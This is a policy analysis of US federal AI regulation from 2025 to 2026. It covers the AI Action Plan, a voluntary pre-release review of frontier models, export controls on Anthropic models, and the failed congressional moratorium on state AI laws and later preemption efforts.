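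Rescinding Biden's chip export rule removed only part of a real barrier. Earlier chip controls stayed in force, and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) pointed out that Commerce announced three steps to strengthen controls at the same time. Commerce promised a replacement rule and withdrew its latest draft in March 2026. The department had called Biden's rule burdensome, but people who had seen the new draft told Reuters reporter Freifeld (2026) that it seemed quite burdensome too.

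### The government's own use of AI

Trump had also given OMB 60 days to revise two Biden memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI. OMB issued the replacements in April 2025. *Memo 25-21* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), usually called M-25-21, directed agencies to drop unnecessary requirements, publish AI strategies and prefer American products. OMB stated that the memo does not govern how agencies regulate AI in the private sector, so it did not change M-21-06.

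A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. It reduces agency reporting and directs agencies to avoid dependence on a single supplier, according to the White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*.

The same fact sheet contrasts the new policy with Biden's "risk-averse approach", but OMB kept parts of that approach. Agencies still had to have Chief AI Officers. OMB replaced Biden's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with one, "high-impact" AI, and kept minimum safeguards for it. If the housing department wanted an AI system to decide who receives a rent subsidy, it would probably have to treat the system as high-impact, arrange an independent review before accepting the risk, and stop using the system if the department could not reduce the risk properly. This puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants to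 use AI, the reverse of M-21-06.

### The red-tape section of the AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its section on red tape says AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and makes five recommendations. The plan gives agencies no new powers, so they can follow each recommendation only as far as existing law allows.

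The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI, and it published the request in September 2025. It needed no special authority to ask, but it cannot repeal another agency's rule, so complaints have no effect until the responsible agency acts on them. The request was also one-sided, because answers would show much more about the burdens rules impose than about the harm they prevent.

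OMB was to work with every agency to revise or repeal anything that "unnecessarily" hinders AI, including formal rules, guidance and agreements between agencies. Its authority comes from the president's supervision of the executive branch and from a general deregulation order, Executive Order 14192 of 31 January 2025. An agency can withdraw guidance quickly, but only Congress can remove an approval requirement that a statute imposes. A technology that Thierer would call "born in regulatory captivity" therefore mostly remains subject to existing requirements. In June 2026 the White House listed Trump's achievements in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It credited the plan with calling for the removal of onerous regulations but named none that an agency had removed. This is only weak evidence that little had happened,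 because a fact sheet can leave things out.

America's AI Action Plan called for a review of all investigations begun under Biden by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, so that none would "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also called for a review of past orders and settlements, so that some could be changed or cancelled. The FTC can reopen its own orders but needs a court to lift an injunction. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of a writing assistant that customers could use to generate false product reviews. The commission concluded that the original complaint did not meet the legal requirements and that the order burdened innovation.

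This recommendation fits poorly with Thierer's position because he relies on consumer protection law to deal with harm after release. The Rytr decision is easier to defend because the complaint was based largely on what customers might do with the tool.

Three weeks after the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, America's AI Action Plan also proposed financial pressure on states, which could keep their laws but might lose federal funding. OMB was to have agencies with discretionary AI funding consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where state rules might make it less effective. An agency can do this only if the statute behind the grant gives it enough discretion. The plan said Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but it gave no test for telling a prudent law from a burdensome one and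 did not say who must prove which kind a law is.

The Federal Communications Commission was to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. An evaluation alone does not displace state law, and the commission would have trouble showing that a state law on hiring software, for example, obstructs its work on communications networks. Trump returned to both ideas in his December 2025 order on state laws.

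The proposal for regulatory sandboxes appears in a separate section on adoption. Under it, agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission would let companies test AI tools quickly if they share the data and results openly. Each agency can waive only the rules that its statutes allow it to waive. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill to create a general procedure for such waivers, which suggests that he thought existing powers were too narrow. Companies still need permission to enter a sandbox, because the agency chooses whom to admit, but they can get it sooner and on easier terms.

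The plan presented sandboxes as a way to help create a "try-first" culture across American industry. The phrase expresses an aim that sounds like permissionless innovation, but it doesn't change anyone's legal duties. The plan also attributed slow adoption partly to "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". A hospital that cannot tell a good diagnostic tool from a bad one may sensibly wait, and removing rules won't help it decide. To address this, the plan called for NIST to bring companies and researchers together to develop national standards.

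### Controls elsewhere in the plan

The term "permissionless innovation" fits the data centre proposals in America's AI Action Plan better than the proposals for AI models. The plan called for exempting many data centres from detailed environmental review and exploring a nationwide water permit that builders could use without notifying the government before construction. Both proposals would ease requirements for permission to build. The plan also called for offering federal land for data centres and keeping power stations from closing too early, which would support the industry without removing a permission requirement.

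They wanted tighter export controls, including new restrictions on components of chip-making equipment and ways to verify where advanced chips are. A company that needs an export licence has to get permission before it sells. They also proposed that research institutions with federal funding use only suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and verify customers, and they wanted this enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Such a rule is plainly ex ante, though Thierer's exception for catastrophic harm could cover it if it is meant to keep dangerous pathogens from people who would misuse them.

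CAISI was meant to test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making weapons. Developers would take part as partners, and any that refused could still release their models.

The government was to contract only with developers whose large language models are "free from top-down ideological bias", and Trump signed an order on this the same month. This is a condition for selling to the government, not a licence, because a developer can still sell the same model to everyone else. But developers often sell one model to many customers, so the condition may also change what the public gets. The standard is also vague enough for officials to apply selectively. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, treats the order as part of an effort to control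 what AI models produce.

Biden's AI order had not given anyone the power to block a model's release, so the White House exaggerates when it says Trump began a new era of innovation by eliminating "overreaching and harmful AI policies". Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) also exaggerates when it describes Trump's approach before 2026 as rapid innovation "without guardrails" to beat China, since his plan included export controls, DNA screening and model testing.

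### A voluntary review of frontier models

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that officials began to reconsider testing before release. In May, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". Trump was about to sign an order in late May but postponed it over fears that it would slow American companies in their race with China. He signed a nearly identical text on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

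Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on secret tests of hacking ability. Officials were to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early to make critical infrastructure more secure. The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes them less exactly as coming before release. Trump also wrote that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

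As written, Trump's order is consistent with permissionless innovation, because a developer can refuse the government's requests and still release its model. In that respect it is milder than Biden's order, which required developers to report test results. But Trump asked for more than test results, including access to the model itself and a say in who else gets it early.

Some free-market advocates had recommended a voluntary arrangement of this kind. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, supported a proposal for developers to share models with CAISI a few weeks before release. It warned that a compulsory "regulatory choke point" would become a tool of political power. A contributor to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, considered the government's benchmark a solid foundation but argued that the review should have been binding.

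Whether the review is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to companies that displease the government. OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). On 12 June Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the public lost access to the models altogether. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the controls to Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and calls them an arbitrary licensing system imposed after release. Anthropic has since released newer public versions of Fable.

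Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given a broad release the "green light". The Center for American Progress concludes that the review is voluntary "in name only". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

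Two cases in one month do not prove that there is a licensing system. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so its treatment may be weak evidence of how officials would treat other companies, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The OpenAI case is better evidence, because the company held back a launch at officials' request and waited 12 days for them to approve a wider one. For GPT-5.6, at least, OpenAI behaved as if it needed permission, although no law required the company to get it.

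The government had little legal authority to insist. Another essay in Just Security argues that compulsory preclearance would need a statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt without one. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that export-control law fits the Anthropic case poorly. Classifying the models themselves as controlled items would have been an alternative, but the category for model weights was to come from the AI Diffusion Rule, which Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded. By removing that barrier in 2025, the administration gave up a power it could have used in 2026. Its weak authority matters less, however, when companies comply with requests and nobody sues.

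Thierer's exception might have justified intervention, since a model that helps criminals break into hospital computers threatens tangible and immediate harm. But his definition requires a compelling case, and outsiders cannot judge one based on classified tests.

Officials had finished the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and discussed it with invited companies the next day. Those companies agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). However, Trump's order classifies only the testing process, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). By September a coalition of groups from left and right was asking for the framework to be published, and open-source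 developers had largely missed the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments, but the lack of a public text is not in dispute. A small developer outside the process cannot look up whether its model is covered or what would happen if it declined a review, so its safest course is to ask the government before releasing anything powerful.

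## Overriding state AI laws and the failed moratorium

Withdrawing federal rules and guidance did not change state law, so a company that needed no federal approval might still have to comply with laws in Colorado or California. By 2025, most new AI rules were coming from the states. Nearly 100 state AI laws were in force that summer and almost 1,000 more proposals were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

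### Replacing state rules or suspending them

Congress can set a federal standard and forbid states to depart from it, which leaves companies with one set of duties instead of 50. It can also stop states from enforcing their own rules without setting a federal standard. Hung (2026) draws this distinction in a law journal article, contrasting statutes that displace conflicting rules with one that "threatens to erase the space for any local voice". The moratorium Congress considered in 2025 would have suspended state rules without supplying federal ones.

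The moratorium also differs from Thierer's definition of permissionless innovation, under which a government may restrict a technology once someone makes a compelling case for doing so. Under the moratorium, even overwhelming evidence of harm would not have given a state any more power to regulate AI. Only Congress or a federal agency could have acted on that evidence.

### What the House text would have stopped

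House Republicans put the moratorium in section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214 (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*). The House-approved text would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, but the laws would have had no effect until the ten years ended.

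The definitions were broad. An AI system was any tool that operates "in whole or in part" using AI, and a statistical model could count as an automated decision system if its score materially influenced a human decision.

The House exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy, such as those that speed up permits. It also meant to exempt generally applicable laws that treated AI the same as other systems with comparable functions, and it exempted any provision that carries a criminal penalty. But the drafters joined the first two exemptions with "and". Read literally, the text exempted a general law only if it treated AI equally and its main purpose was to promote AI, which is true of hardly any general law. A court might have rejected that reading, and senators later changed the word to "or".

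A state might let a singer sue anyone who clones her voice with AI, and also make the cloning a crime. The House text would have let prosecutors keep bringing charges, but the singer would probably have lost her right to sue, because the law creates civil liability that applies only to AI. She would have been more likely to keep that right under a law against unauthorised imitation by any method.

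General consumer-protection laws had the strongest claim to an exemption. If the company behind the tenant chatbot overstated its accuracy in advertising, a state attorney general could sue under the law that covers every other advertiser. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper against an earlier House draft, argues that this exemption would not have protected any state law, because AI usually replaces a person rather than another system, leaving courts with no comparable system to consider. The objection has some force for medical or legal advice, but it is overstated, since the ban on false advertising also covers companies that sell ordinary legal software.

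Thierer's central case for permissionless innovation is that companies can release products freely while remaining subject to ordinary liability. Under the moratorium, keeping that liability depended on this exemption. If it had failed, companies would have been immune from much of state law, and people harmed by AI would have lost the remedies he relies on.

The House text would clearly have stopped states from requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, because such a requirement applies only to AI and consists largely of documentation. It would also have blocked broader laws such as Colorado's, according to MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*. But a requirement only to publish and report is compatible with Thierer's default, so the moratorium would have barred states from adopting a kind of rule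 that permissionless innovation allows.

### From a ban to a funding condition

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from such bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. The House had attached its ban to $500 million for modernising the Commerce Department's computers. Weil (2025) wrote in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that it "strains credulity" to call the ban a necessary condition of that spending.

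Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different version of the moratorium on 5 June. He moved the $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for high-speed internet, and made compliance with the moratorium a condition of funding. The full text, which the advocacy group TCAI reproduced in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), kept the ten-year term but dropped the House version's exemption for criminal penalties. That exemption would have protected, for example, a prosecutor enforcing a law against AI voice cloning.

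Cruz's committee called the state programme "optional" in *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*. The Center for American Progress disputed this reading of the June text because the clause containing the ban applied to every "eligible entity", meaning every state, and did not mention a grant. The committee then specified that the condition would not cover all the existing broadband money, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the provision.

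States still had reason to worry about their existing grants. *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that if a state took any of the new money and then broke the moratorium, Commerce could withdraw all its broadband funding. It added that companies could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its laws, whatever Commerce decided. Utah had been allocated $317 million, according to Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The final version reserved $25 million of the new fund for negotiating bulk purchases, so an equal division of the rest among 50 states would have given each $9.5 million, less than a thirtieth of what Utah would have put at risk.

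On 29 June Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Her state's ELVIS Act restricts AI imitations of musicians' voices. Their text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, shortened the moratorium to five years and applied it only to states that accepted the new money. States could still enforce general laws, such as those on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's voice or likeness, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

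That condition might have undone the concession. In *The AI Moratorium*, a second commentary under the same title, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that the ELVIS Act would probably fail the test because its burden falls almost entirely on AI companies. Thierer disagreed in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. He thought the list only clarified an existing exemption and expected states to stretch it to regulate AI under another name. Arnold and Bullock are more convincing about the ELVIS Act, since a law written against AI cloning burdens AI more than anything else, though Thierer's reading works better for ordinary consumer-protection law. Under either reading, the moratorium would still have blocked safety-reporting requirements in a state that took the money.

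### How the deal collapsed

Blackburn withdrew on the night of 30 June. She said the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should first pass "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. She then joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to strike the whole provision. Cruz blamed outside interests, urged senators to remove the provision and voted for the amendment. It passed 99–1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, according to the floor log of the U.S. Senate (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed Trump's wider bill, cast the only vote against.

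The near-unanimous tally probably overstates the opposition, because the deal was already dead and supporters had little to gain by defending it. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 other senators wanted to strike the provision, they needed four Republicans to join them. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had opposed it alongside Blackburn, as The Texas Tribune (2025) reported, and Inside Privacy lists Susan Collins among the amendment's sponsors. Even with Blackburn's support, then, Cruz would have lost narrowly unless the compromise had won over one of the other four. His claim that it could have "passed easily" is doubtful, but the Senate was probably split almost evenly. Jim Steyer, head of the children's group Common Sense Media and an opponent of the moratorium, also thought it had looked likely to survive hours earlier, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP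 bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025).

Senators who voted against this moratorium did not necessarily oppose preemption itself. Blackburn wanted federal protections to come first. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell welcomed the chance to write a national framework. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for technology, promised to keep seeking preemption.

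### The argument over 50 sets of rules

Supporters of the moratorium argued that the AI market crosses state lines. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Senator Bernie Moreno told Fortune (2025), and the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. That power allows Congress to act, but it isn't a reason to block state laws without federal rules to replace them. States have long regulated medical practice, insurance and road traffic, even when the companies involved are national. Opponents also called the states laboratories of democracy. Advocates of permissionless innovation have trouble dismissing this argument because they defend trial and error in technology. They can answer that an AI developer cannot easily keep one state's experiment inside that state. This is a fair point about rules on how companies build models, but a weaker one about rules on how a local landlord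 uses them.

The second premise was that differing state laws raise costs. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer warned of the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks", citing more than 1,000 pending measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. But the number of pending measures is weak evidence of cost, because many bills never become law and a bill "related to" AI may impose no requirements on developers. Thierer called state rules "costly" when he defended the compromise but gave no estimate, and Trump gave none in his December order.

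The state laws on frontier models, passed or completed after the vote, allow a rough check on the cost of complying with several states' rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours for a report (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). A developer can meet both reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and one framework might serve all three states. The total cost is therefore closer to the cost of complying with the strictest law, plus lawyers' fees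 for comparing definitions, than to the cost of complying with all three separately, though it would be much higher if one state required what another forbade.

Supporters of the moratorium also said that state laws would hurt small firms most. The logic is sound, because legal advice costs a start-up about as much as it costs a large company. A $200,000 bill would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $1 million, but 0.02 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $1 billion. The argument is strongest for laws such as Colorado's, which cover businesses that use AI as well as those that build it. But legislators can exempt small firms, as New York did by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large companies also wanted the moratorium, which Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*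 (2025) describes as a top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta.

The last premise was that delay helps China. This needs evidence that state laws were slowing American developers, and Trump's own account suggests otherwise. In December 2025 he credited his policies with attracting trillions of dollars of AI investment, though states had been passing AI laws throughout. Opponents argued that accountability would speed adoption because people use products they trust, but neither side measured the effect.

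Child safety was the hardest issue for the moratorium's supporters. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who blames a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to senators that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability". Thierer could answer that common-law claims like negligence would survive, but the wording was loose enough for companies to contest this in court, and a bereaved family would have had to pay legal fees to settle the question.

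Forty state attorneys general objected that Congress was offering no federal protection in exchange for a pause on state AI laws. Supporters answered that a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework, a rationale that the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) sets out. But a pause would also have removed much of the industry's reason to bargain for a framework. According to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Blackburn objected on the Senate floor that Congress had failed to pass its own bills on privacy and deepfakes, while the states had acted.

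### Trump's order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), in an attempt to restrain state AI laws without Congress. The order went much further than M-21-06's brief passage on state laws. It gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones.

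States on the list were to lose access to broadband money left over after network construction, as far as federal law allowed. Trump also told agencies to consider limiting other discretionary grants to states that had no conflicting AI law or promised not to enforce one during the grant. This built on the funding idea in the AI Action Plan. He did not say how to tell an onerous law from a reasonable one, although Commerce had to list laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that might force unconstitutional disclosures.

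An executive order cannot preempt state law because it only directs the executive branch. Overriding a state law takes a federal statute or an agency rule made under one. Trump largely accepted this by asking his advisers to draft legislation. The task force can argue that a state law unlawfully burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with a federal regulation, but judges decide. The administration had few federal AI regulations to cite because it had not wanted them.

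The other measures have similar limits. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, which would need a statutory basis. The Federal Trade Commission was to issue a policy statement explaining when its ban on deception overrides state laws on AI outputs, but such statements do not bind courts. Experts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025) expected legal trouble over the broadband condition. The Senate had struck a broadband condition five months earlier, which makes it harder for Commerce to claim that Congress wanted one.

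Several large states continued to regulate AI despite the order. California's frontier AI law took effect the next month, Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, and New York opened registration for developers that autumn. The threat to funding may have discouraged legislators elsewhere from introducing bills, but there would be little evidence of this.

Trump's planned legislation would not override state laws on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI. These exceptions did not apply to the task force or the funding conditions, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law.

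### Preemption with federal duties

In 2026 members of Congress again proposed preempting state AI laws, this time alongside new federal duties. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would leave in place state laws on how people use or deploy AI.

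The voice-cloning law and the consumer-protection law would therefore survive, at least if courts treated them as rules about use. The safety-reporting duty would become federal. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, secure their models and respond to serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could enforce these standards. A California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data would be among the laws overridden.

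Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turns a federal minimum for state regulation into a maximum. If a new danger appeared in how companies build models, states could not respond for three years. This drawback is real, but much smaller than that of a ten-year ban with no federal duties.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in September that Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. The plan would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

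Such a power would amount to licensing if the developer had to prove safety, but not if the government had to prove a danger. Either version would differ greatly from the moratorium Cruz sponsored in 2025, which would have imposed no duties on developers.

Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.
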